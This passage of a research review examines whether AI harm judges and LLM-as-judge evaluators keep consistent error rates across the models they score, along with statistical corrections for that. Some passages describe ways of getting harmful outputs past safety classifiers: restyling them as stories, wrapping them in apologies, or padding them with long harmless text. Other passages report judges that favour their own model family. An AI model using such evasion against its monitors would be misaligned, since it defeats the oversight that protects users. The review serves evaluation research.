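Some of these changes must be noise, since *HarmBench*'s 600 labelled outputs leave few for each generator. Others look too large to be noise. Aegis-Guard-Defensive's F1 score of 31.2 on Llama 2's outputs means that it made more than four mistakes for every harmful output it correctly flagged, while Llama-Guard2 made fewer than one. A judge's F1 varies between generators partly because some produce harmful text more often than others, but that can't explain why two judges change places, because both scored the same outputs.

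*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests four judges on newer generators, using human labels for 6,642 outputs from two Gemma 3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. The judges' accuracy depended on the model they were judging. On answers to plain harmful requests, the *HarmBench* classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama and 58% for the larger Gemma, on samples where guessing would give 50%. But people labelled only outputs that another judge, the classifier from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had already flagged. This makes any judge with the same false alarms look especially inaccurate, so the results are a poor guide to which judge is best on ordinary outputs.

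### How far do other recent studies confirm AggreFact?

Most recent comparisons of judges don't report results by generator, so they can't show whether the ranking changes from one generator to another. FaithBench has a suitable design, since ten models summarized the same passages. But Bao and colleagues and the later retest in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* both give one pooled score per judge. Splitting the scores by generator would also leave very small samples. For example, only about ten of the summaries by Command-R, the least faithful of the ten models, were acceptable.

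*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) used far more systems, comparing 48 judges by how closely their rankings of 63 chatbots matched a ranking based on human votes. The judges that did best at choosing between individual answers on another benchmark were not always the best at ranking systems. As in AggreFact, a judge's rank depended on the test. But all 48 judges scored the same 63 systems, and *JuStRank* didn't repeat the comparison on only the older or only the newer ones. It also mentions other possible reasons for the mismatch, such as slightly different prompts and developers tuning their judges for the other benchmark.

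*Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranks judges on three benchmarks of general quality and finds that some judges' ranks change considerably between benchmarks. The benchmarks differ in their prompts and kind of task as well as their generators, so we can't tell which of these differences causes the changes in rank.

The top-ranked detector was more stable in a study of summarization. In *Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization*, Chan, Zeng and Ji (2023) trained five detectors to name the type of error in AggreFact summaries. Their own detector had the highest F1 score in all three age groups of summarization systems, although it led by only 0.01 points in the middle group. The order below first place changed, with a detector based on the language model BERT falling from second on old systems to last on the newest. First place may have been stable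 partly because the summaries were divided at random, so the detectors had probably trained on other outputs from the same systems.

### What else changed along with the systems?

The age groups in AggreFact differ in several ways besides the systems they contain, including the quality of the summaries, the types of error and the datasets that supplied the labels. Its results therefore don't establish that judges need testing on more systems.

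Changes in the types of error seem to explain little of the decline. Tang and colleagues distinguish errors that add information from outside the article from errors that misstate what the article says. On CNN/DM, QAFactEval caught about 73% of unfaithful summaries of the first type and 55% of the second, so it would do worse on systems with a larger share of misstatements. But outside information made up around half of the errors in every age group, and its share fell only slightly over time. Even if that share had fallen by ten percentage points, QAFactEval's sensitivity would have dropped by only about two points and its balanced accuracy by one. The actual drop in balanced accuracy was almost 19 points.

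These categories are broad and based on uncertain labels. FRANK and another dataset, XSumFaith, share many summaries, yet their annotators reported very different mixes of errors. While removing duplicates, Tang and colleagues also found 100 summaries to which two datasets gave contradictory labels. In 98 of these cases, the two datasets were FRANK and XSumFaith.

More likely, newer systems make subtler errors of every type. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested the effect of difficulty directly, using summaries by older models and newer language models, including those in LLM-AggreFact. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. Summaries counted as easy if the classifier was confident and right, and as hard if it was confident and wrong. All six metrics they tested did worse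 on the hard summaries, but the two oldest, QuestEval and SummaC-Conv, declined especially sharply.

A test with more hard summaries could therefore change the ranking of metrics even if the same systems wrote all of them. This result comes partly from the definition of "hard", since any metric that relies on word overlap will do badly on summaries chosen because word overlap is misleading. If better systems produce more such summaries, testing on one strong system might reveal more about a metric than testing on ten weak ones.

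In AggreFact, the ranking that carried over badly was based on the old group of 14 models, while the newest group had only three, so there is no sign that the number of systems was the problem. The old group did, however, lack any system like BART.

The number of systems does limit how finely a test can rank judges for leaderboard use. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on nine chatbots. Two judges had a τ of 0.889, two had 0.667 and one had 0.167. Nine systems form only 36 pairs, and the gap between 0.889 and 0.667 comes from four of them. A different nine systems could plausibly reverse that gap. The study also found that nine systems were too few to tell, from the rankings alone, whether the judges' disagreements with people were systematic or random.

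None of the studies above isolated the effect of the number of systems. That would require one large pool of systems whose answers to the same prompts were labeled by the same annotators. Researchers could then draw random groups of three, six or twelve systems, keep the total number of labels constant, and count how often the best judge on a group was also the best on the systems left out.

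## Does a judge make the same errors on every system?

Judges react to how an output is written as well as what it contains, and models write differently, so a judge's error rates on one system may not apply to another. If its mistakes depended only on content, researchers could learn the rates for every model from one system that produced enough outputs of every kind.

### Apologies, style and length

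Models often apologize when they refuse a harmful request, so a judge that passed every answer containing an apology would often agree with human raters. It would wrongly pass answers from a model that apologizes and then does what the request asked.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models for this weakness. They paired answers to safety-related prompts with copies that differed only by an opening apology, and asked each judge which version was safer. The correct verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time, with a net win rate of 97% (100% means the apologetic version always won, and 0% means no preference). Command R chose the original more often, at −49%, and Command R Plus was close to neutral, at −2%.

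In a second experiment, which was closer to normal use, the judges compared answers from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers. This raised that model's win rate by ten percentage points or more with five of the judges, including 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo, but lowered it by eight points with Command R.

Judges that agreed more with human labels weren't reliably more resistant to surface features such as apologies. As Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out, if 80% of the safe answers in a labelled set contain an apology, high agreement can't show whether a judge recognizes safety or just detects apologies. A judge that relies on apologies would look accurate on the sampled systems but may fail on a system that phrases its answers differently. The judges tested compared two answers at a time, though, while many safety benchmarks score each answer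 separately.

The restyling test by Eiras and colleagues, described earlier, used separate verdicts. Rewriting outputs as stories had the largest effect, raising the *HarmBench* judge's miss rate by 0.24. The table converts the results for this style into sensitivity and specificity.

| Judge | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, story | Specificity, original | Specificity, story | J, original | J, story |
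|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| LLaMA Guard | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| WildGuard | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Three judges flagged fewer outputs, both harmful and acceptable, and LLaMA Guard flagged more of both. WildGuard and LLaMA Guard mostly changed how readily they flagged anything, and lost little of their ability to tell harmful outputs from acceptable ones. A researcher with labels from the new system could partly undo such a shift by choosing a new cut-off. Accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the shift, since WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91% while its miss rate rose sixfold.

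Of the other styles, a formal news tone doubled the *HarmBench* judge's miss rate to 24%, while bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges.

Length seems to matter less than one might expect if the content stays the same. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model reword answers at greater length, win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. Adding harmless content can have a larger effect. When Eiras and colleagues appended a long harmless passage to each output, WildGuard passed all 50 harmful outputs as safe. They designed this as an attack on the judge, so ordinary outputs should rarely cause such a severe failure. But a model that surrounds harmful material with background and warnings may cause a milder version of it.

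### Partial refusals

Many answers are neither a clear refusal nor full compliance. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) describes answers that open with a disclaimer but still help with the harmful goal, and others that sound cooperative but contain nothing usable. The benchmark therefore scores two properties separately, each from 0 to 2. Legitimization is the extent to which an answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and enablement is the extent to which it helps someone carry it out. In nine of the eleven harm categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. An answer that condemns a crime but gives usable instructions for it scores 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, so it counts as a violation.

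People also find these distinctions difficult. When nine reviewers independently labelled 40 answers, their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a single five-point scale and counts level 3 and above as harmful. Level 2 includes answers that seem to engage but give "incomplete information", while level 3 includes answers with "incomplete instructions". Some hedged answers therefore count as harmless and others as harmful.

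A judge that ignores style completely can still have different error rates on different systems if some produce more borderline outputs than others. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones. Its accuracy would be 91.5% on a system with 10% borderline outputs and 77.5% on a system with 50%. A test on the first system would overestimate the judge's accuracy on the second by 14 percentage points, even though the judge treats identical outputs the same way.

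### Measuring system dependence

*A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) proposes a way to measure how much a translation metric's errors depend on the system being scored. It illustrates this with 15 Chinese–English systems from WMT23, the 2023 edition of an annual translation competition, and XCOMET, the metric that agreed best with human scores that year. For the human scores, experts marked errors and deducted points according to severity, so a perfect translation scores 0 and worse ones score below 0.

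The researchers first fit a global curve, which gives the average human score for each metric score when all systems are pooled. They use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the metric score rises. They then fit a separate curve for each system. These curves differ, so the same XCOMET score can correspond to different human scores. A score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for the system Lan-BridgeMT and −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy.

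To find out how much a system gains or loses from this, the researchers convert its metric scores into human scores with the global curve and average them. They subtract the system's actual human average, and the result is the expected deviation:

expected deviation = average human score predicted by the global curve − actual average human score.

A positive deviation means the metric overrates the system. The final measure, SysDep, is the largest deviation minus the smallest. The table shows five of the 15 systems, including the ones with the largest and smallest deviations.

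| System | Actual human average | Predicted by global curve | Expected deviation | Human rank | XCOMET rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.10 | −2.92 | −0.82 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT4-5shot | −2.31 | −2.80 | −0.49 | 2 | 1 |
| ONLINE-A | −3.79 | −3.81 | −0.03 | 6 | 8 |
| ONLINE-M | −5.43 | −4.91 | 0.53 | 12 | 15 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.57 | −4.58 | 2.00 | 15 | 12 |

XCOMET's SysDep is therefore 2.82, which is large compared with the 4.47 points that separate the best and worst systems' human averages. XCOMET agrees closely with people, yet its SysDep is higher than the 1.58 of GEMBA-MQM, a metric in the same competition that prompts a language model to find translation errors.

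Some difference between systems would appear by chance even if the metric treated them all alike. To estimate how much, von Däniken and colleagues randomly split the ratings of a single system in half ten times and treated the halves as 20 systems. XCOMET's highest SysDep on these halves was 0.68, far below the 2.82 for the real systems. For English–German, where people had rated fewer translations, the highest SysDep was 2.44 on the halves and 2.83 on the real systems, so most of the apparent dependence there could be noise.

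SysDep also has a less obvious weakness as a measure of unequal treatment. A metric that gave every translation a random score would treat all systems alike, but its global curve would be flat and would predict the same average for each of them. Its SysDep would therefore be about 4.47, the whole gap between the best and worst systems. Any inaccurate metric has this problem to some degree, because uncertain scores pull the predictions towards the middle, which underrates good systems and overrates bad ones, as the table shows. The gap between −5.2 and −10.2 must also partly reflect NLLB-Greedy's worse translations.

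But random error can't easily explain everything in the table. XCOMET gave NLLB-Greedy a higher average score than ONLINE-M, while human raters scored NLLB-Greedy 1.1 points lower on average. Errors that affected all systems equally would shrink a gap of that size but probably wouldn't reverse it.

The same issue arises with a harm judge that only flags or passes outputs. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity 0.9 on two systems. If half of the first system's outputs are harmful, 89% of its flagged outputs will be truly harmful. If only a tenth of the second system's outputs are harmful, the figure will be 47%, even though the judge's error rates are the same. For such judges, comparing sensitivity and specificity directly across systems is better, because neither depends on how common harmful outputs are.

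### Harm judges on different models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the most direct recent attempt to compare harm judges across models. As reported earlier, it found that the *HarmBench* judge was 45% accurate on Llama and 58% accurate on the larger Gemma model.

The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and had an outside service label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642 (one passage gives 6,442, apparently a slip). Of these, 1,437 (22%) were harmful and 5,205 (78%) were harmless, though the text reverses the percentages. To compare models, the team used a subset of 2,746 outputs. Half of those from each combination of model and prompting method were harmful, so a difference in accuracy can't come from one model being harmful more often.

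The subset covers 20 combinations, so each would have about 137 outputs if they were equal in size. With samples that small, a gap of 13 points is only about twice its standard error. This pair is also an illustration chosen from many possible pairs, which makes a chance difference more likely. The gap is therefore suggestive, but confirming it would require a larger sample.

The bigger limitation is that people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged. Every harmless output in the set is therefore one that judge wrongly flagged, and the plain refusals that are easiest to recognize as harmless are largely missing. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 60% of harmless outputs like these but only 2% of other harmless outputs. Its specificity would be 0.40 on the labelled set, but 0.95 in ordinary use if outputs like these made up 5% of all harmless outputs. The near-chance accuracy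 in the paper's title therefore doesn't describe how these judges perform on unfiltered outputs.

The filter may also affect the comparison between models, because it may have made different kinds of mistakes on each one. It could explain why the judges were sometimes almost unanimous but wrong, since it favours outputs that mislead judges in general.

Unlike the shifts caused by restyling, these errors were hard to repair with a new cut-off. On Llama's outputs, one judge, JailJudge, had a 0.48 to 0.64 chance of scoring a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a harmless one, depending on the prompting method. Guessing would give 0.5. The same filter applies to this result.

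Figures from the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark also suggest that a judge's error rates can differ between sets of systems. Maple and colleagues checked their judge, an ensemble of language models, on 859 human-labelled answers from 12 systems. It missed 16.4% of the violating answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. If those rates held elsewhere, the judge would flag between 37.9% and 83.6% of any system's answers, however many were actually violating. On the eight systems in the benchmark, it flagged only 18.65% of the answers to jailbreak prompts.

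The judge's false-alarm rate must therefore have been much lower on the benchmark than on the labelled answers. The change of systems is only one possible reason. The benchmark also used 264 harmful requests, compared with 15 in the labelled set, and the team left one type of prompt out of the results because the judge couldn't handle it properly. Maple and colleagues warn that the judge's errors may vary between systems and with the length and format of answers, but they report its error rates only for the labelled set as a whole. Without separate rates for each system, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the change of systems.

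### When a judge's confidence changes meaning

Some classifiers also output a confidence score. An operator can use this score to decide which outputs to block or send to a person, but only if a given score means the same thing for every model. Liu and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In the *HarmBench* data, Llama-Guard's gap was 10.5 percentage points on outputs from Llama 2 and 49.4 on outputs from Solar.

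Liu and colleagues suggest that narrow training is responsible. Meta trained Llama-Guard on responses from its own Llama models, and the Aegis-Guard classifiers were trained on Mistral's responses, while the training data for WildGuard and the *HarmBench* classifiers included responses from a wider range of models. The F1 scores partly support this explanation. WildGuard's ranged from 80.0 to 94.5 across the ten generators, compared with 31.2 to 89.3 for Aegis-Guard-Defensive. But the Llama-based *HarmBench* classifier's scores spanned 29 points, almost as much as Llama-Guard's 30.

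Broader training data may make a judge more accurate on unfamiliar models, but the confidence results don't show that it makes the gap between the judge's confidence and accuracy consistent. WildGuard's gap ranged from 9.2 to 37.3 points across generators, a wider spread than Aegis-Guard-Defensive's 22.2 to 40.8. Small samples for each generator probably exaggerate these ranges.

### Does a judge favour its own relatives?

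A prompted language model may also give higher scores to text that resembles its own. This matters for safety benchmarks because the same few companies build many of the judges and many of the models being judged. For example, *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to judge answers about risks to children, including some from GPT-5.4 itself.

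A high score for a judge's own answers isn't evidence of favouritism if the answers really are better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by collecting human scores for 5,364 answers and summaries from nine models, which also served as judges. Their regression breaks each judge's score into parts:

judge's score = judge's general leniency + slope × human score + bonus for its own output + bonus for its family's output.

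The full equation also adjusts for the quality being rated, such as helpfulness or faithfulness. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B was harsher on its own outputs than on others, especially when rating faithfulness. Even a bias of 0.02 could matter, because the average scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by only about that much.

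The bonuses may be overestimates, particularly for the strongest models. Human ratings contain random error, so the regression doesn't fully adjust for real differences in quality, and the remaining differences can look like favouritism. The results changed little when the researchers replaced human scores with scores from judges in other families. The test covered question answering and summarization and excluded potentially harmful requests.

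In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) kept the answers the same and changed the judge, using four families of open models and 9,312 comparisons of general quality. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three. This same-family advantage ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. No judge scored its own outputs; the same-family answers came from a model of a different size.

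Simply comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have been misleading. For the Qwen judge, the difference is 16 points, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. For Yi, whose answers were the weakest, the difference is roughly zero, despite an actual advantage of 7.6 points.

Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. On average, the judges gave each word fragment about twice the probability when the text came from their own family. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the family effect shrank by 61%, although the adjustment can't prove that familiarity caused the effect. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) similarly reports that writing style and the data used in a judge's later training influence how much it favours its own answers.

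*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed style from the comparison by having ten language models judge sets of story constraints that they and other models had picked from a shared list. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, they no longer preferred their own and slightly preferred those of other models. Telling a judge that a selection was its own raised the score even when the label was false. Hiding model names is therefore a sensible precaution, but it can't remove a preference that comes from the text itself.

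Other studies found no family preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared scores for three models on the same questions, after adjusting for human scores and for ratings by judges from other families. The largest family effect was 0.035 standard deviations, well within the range expected by chance. However, a sample of only three models is weak evidence about other families.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) is more relevant to harm because it evaluates models acting as mental health counsellors. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, agreed on whether a response was harmful in 60.3% of cases for GPT-3.5, 61.9% for Gemini 2.5 and 40.6% for Llama 3.1. The paper treats these figures as evidence against self-preference, which it argues would have raised agreement on OpenAI's models. But if GPT-4o-mini were lenient towards other OpenAI models, an unrelated judge should disagree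 with it more often about them. Without human labels, the comparison can't show whether self-preference occurred or which judge was wrong about Llama.

More capable judges won't necessarily be less biased toward their own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. But when a model's own answer was wrong and the alternative was right, stronger models chose their own answer more often than weaker ones did. This may be partly because strong models make mistakes mainly on difficult questions, where errors are harder to spot. Having the judge reason before giving its verdict reduced this tendency.

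A labelled set can show whether a judge favours its own model family only if it contains enough outputs from that family and from others. In the *JailbreakBench* set, 190 of the 200 attack items came from the same family as the chosen judge, Llama-3-70B, counting Vicuna, which is a fine-tuned version of Llama. The other ten came from Mistral, which is far too few to show whether the judge treats other families differently.

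## What do uneven errors do to comparisons between models?

Most readers of a safety leaderboard want to know which model produces less harm. A judge whose error rates differ between two models can rank them in the wrong order, and scoring more outputs won't fix the mistake.

### How the more harmful model can look safer

As described earlier, a judge's flagged rate, p, combines the harmful outputs it catches with the acceptable ones it wrongly flags. If θ is the share of outputs that are truly harmful,

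p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose a judge has 95% specificity on both model A and model B, but its sensitivity is 90% on A and 60% on B, perhaps because B surrounds harmful material with warnings.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Harmful and flagged | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| Acceptable but flagged | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Flagged rate | 13.5% | 11.6% |

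Model B looks safer than Model A even though it is more harmful. The judge would flag B less often than A until B's true rate of harmful outputs reached about 15.5%. With 100,000 outputs from each model, the margin of error on the difference would be only about 0.3 percentage points, so the wrong conclusion would look certain.

Differences in specificity usually distort comparisons more than differences in sensitivity, because most outputs are acceptable. At a harm rate of 10%, losing one point of specificity raises the flagged rate by 0.9 points, while losing one point of sensitivity lowers it by 0.1. If two models both had a true harm rate of 2%, and a judge had 90% sensitivity on both but 95% specificity on the first and 97% on the second, it would flag 6.7% of the first model's outputs and 4.7% of the second's.

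A judge can be equally accurate on two equally harmful models and still make one look more harmful. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each model's responses are truly harmful and the judge is 80% accurate on both models, yet it flags 60% of one model's responses and 46% of the other's. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on the first model, and 0.76 and 0.84 on the second. Youden's J is 0.6 on both, so equal J doesn't prevent the false difference either.

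A judge's errors can also count most against the best models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider a judge that marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each model's answers with its own. If every model answers correctly wherever the judge does, and on some other questions too, the judge marks those extra correct answers wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. In a less extreme test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama-3-70B answered 79% of questions correctly, but using its answers as the key badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models. This problem applies more directly to tests of correctness than to tests of harm, because a harm judge doesn't normally answer the same prompt as the model.

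Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge that agrees with the true labels 90% of the time on every model could still overstate one model's score by ten points and understate another's by ten. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is certain to be right only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

### When can two attack success rates be compared?

Jailbreak studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack produced a response that the judge counted as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two such rates is meaningful if the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the reported rates measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

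One example of incoherence from Chouldechova and colleagues is a study that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack generated 392 responses to each request and counted as successful if the one picked by a scoring model was harmful, while the second generated only one response. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would include at least one success 98% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, using highly random sampling, at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model, though it used a different judge.

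Repeated attempts also multiply a judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 acceptable responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives an example with Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt. Best-of-N had the highest success rate in one comparison of attacks, but it came last when the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that were correct. This adjustment removes false alarms but doesn't add harmful responses that the judge missed. False alarms would similarly make a model look less safe if it received more attempts than another model.

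Poorly chosen prompts can make a safety measurement invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from the study of 17 jailbreaks. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one request, would be borderline for seven, and would be clearly acceptable for two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety.

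A comparison between models can also fail because of the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4-based judge both often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake on other models. In the same study, the rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. If each judge did better than chance and had the same error rates on both models, they should agree on which model was more vulnerable. Unless the reversal is due to chance, at least one judge's error rates differed between the two models.

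The two conditions are sufficient for a meaningful comparison, but a study that meets them imperfectly can still be informative. Suppose a judge's specificity is 95% and its sensitivity is between 60% and 90% on each model. If it flags 40% of one model's responses and 5% of another's, the first model is clearly more harmful. If the flagged rates are 13.5% and 11.6%, either model could be more harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target system, which would let readers tell these cases apart.

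### Correcting scores with one calibration set

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can work backwards from the flagged rate to the true one. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

estimated θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ J.

This gives the correct rate for both models. For model A, it is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85 = 0.10, and for model B, with its own error rates, it is (0.116 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.55 = 0.12.

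Lee and colleagues argue for using this correction routinely. Raw scores are biased in a predictable direction. For instance, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity overstates harm rates below one third and understates those above it. Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They estimated the judge's error rates from a random tenth of the data and used them to correct six models' win rates on the rest. The correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points on average.

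The formula's main practical advantage is that once people have labelled a calibration set, researchers can reuse it and only need to run the judge on each new model's outputs. Because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common harm is, a calibration set in which half the outputs are harmful can correct the score of a model with a 2% harm rate. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where half of the test answers were correct. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased as the share of correct answers in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%.

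This correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every system it scores. The simulation used the same rates throughout, and random splits of the same data can't test that assumption. The evidence in the previous section gives reasons to doubt it for harm judges. If researchers calibrate the judge on model A and apply the result to model B, they get (0.116 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85, or 7.8%, for B instead of 12%. B is 1.9 points below A in the raw scores and 2.2 points below in the corrected scores, so the correction makes the comparison worse.

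Sometimes the result is obviously wrong. Maple and colleagues' judge flagged far fewer answers on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark than its error rates on the labelled answers would allow, so correcting its score with those rates would give a violation rate of −42%. An estimate of 7.8% could also be wrong, but the error would be harder to notice because 7.8% is a possible rate.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that features such as length or style could break the assumption. They suggest estimating error rates separately for, say, short and long answers, then correcting each group and combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another method that builds a judge's error rates into the estimate, and it includes a version for judges whose performance varies across kinds of output. Such grouping helps only if the judge's error rates within each group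 are the same for every model.

### Correcting scores with the new model's own labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids this assumption by using human labels for a random sample of the new model's own outputs. Researchers subtract the judge's flagged rate on the sample from the human rate, then add the difference to the judge's flagged rate on the model's other outputs. Suppose the judge flags 11.6% of model B's other outputs. In a labelled sample of 500, it flags 53 (10.6%), while people find 55 harmful (11.0%). The PPI estimate is 11.6% + 0.4%, or 12.0%.

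PPI++ is a refinement that gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimated θ = human rate in sample + λ × (flagged rate on other outputs − flagged rate in sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves the judge out. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a judge whose J is close to 0 gets almost no weight. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so its estimates become extremely unstable as J approaches 0.

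*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same population. The table applies the paper's formulas to models A and B. It shows how many human labels each method needs to match the precision of 1,000 labels used without a judge, assuming that the judge scores an unlimited number of outputs.

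| Method, with labels from the model itself | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 796 | 2,210 |
| PPI | 598 | 871 |
| PPI++ | 443 | 688 |

For model B, Rogan–Gladen needs more than twice as many labels as estimating without a judge. If researchers are labelling the new model's outputs anyway, PPI++ is clearly better.

PPI requires the labelled sample to resemble the outputs being scored. In the simulation by Lee and colleagues, PPI became biased as soon as the calibration and test sets contained different shares of correct answers. Researchers who deliberately label extra harmful outputs therefore have to reweight them. Still, drawing the sample at random makes it representative, and researchers have no similar way to make a judge treat two models alike.

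### A test on exam questions

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when two models share a calibration set. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Mistral Large then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key provided the true labels.

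Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration. He estimated the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, to imitate a team that has labels for its current model but not for a competing one. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, divided between the two models. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
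|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.003 | +0.048 |
| Raw judge scores | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration, twice the labels | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
| PPI++ | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |

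In biology, Gemma was about five percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the estimate from shared calibration put it 33 points behind, and the interval for that estimate excluded zero. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma.

Division by J explains why the correction made matters worse. When both models share the same error rates, the specificity terms in their Rogan–Gladen estimates cancel, leaving

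estimated difference = difference in judge scores ÷ J.

If the judge had treated both models as it treated Qwen, the true difference of +0.048 would have produced a difference in scores of about +0.018. Sharing calibration divides this by J, which is 0.38 here, and so multiplies it by roughly 2.6 to recover the true value. But the actual difference in scores was −0.127, and the formula multiplied the error by 2.6 as well. Fiedler shows that any method that shares calibration between models has to divide by J. Even PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula if its labels come from a different model, so the important choice is which model's outputs people label.

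In general, if researchers calibrate a judge on one model and apply the result to another, the new model's estimate is off by

[θ × difference in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × difference in specificity] ÷ J,

where the differences are the new model's rates minus the old one's. Most answers in Fiedler's test were correct, so differences in sensitivity mattered most. In a safety benchmark, where harm is usually rare, differences in specificity matter most. If the judge's specificity were two points lower on a new model with a 10% harm rate, and J were 0.85 on the old one, shared calibration would overstate the new model's rate by about two points.

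In biology, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. PPI++ relies largely on the labelled answers when the judge is this weak, so it may have missed because the labelled third of the questions was unrepresentative. Fiedler repeated the analysis with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, and on law and engineering questions. Over the eight combinations of judge and subject, the PPI++ interval contained the true difference seven times. The shared-calibration interval contained it twice, no more often than the interval for raw scores. The eight tests aren't independent, since they all compare the same two models and the judges marked the same answers.

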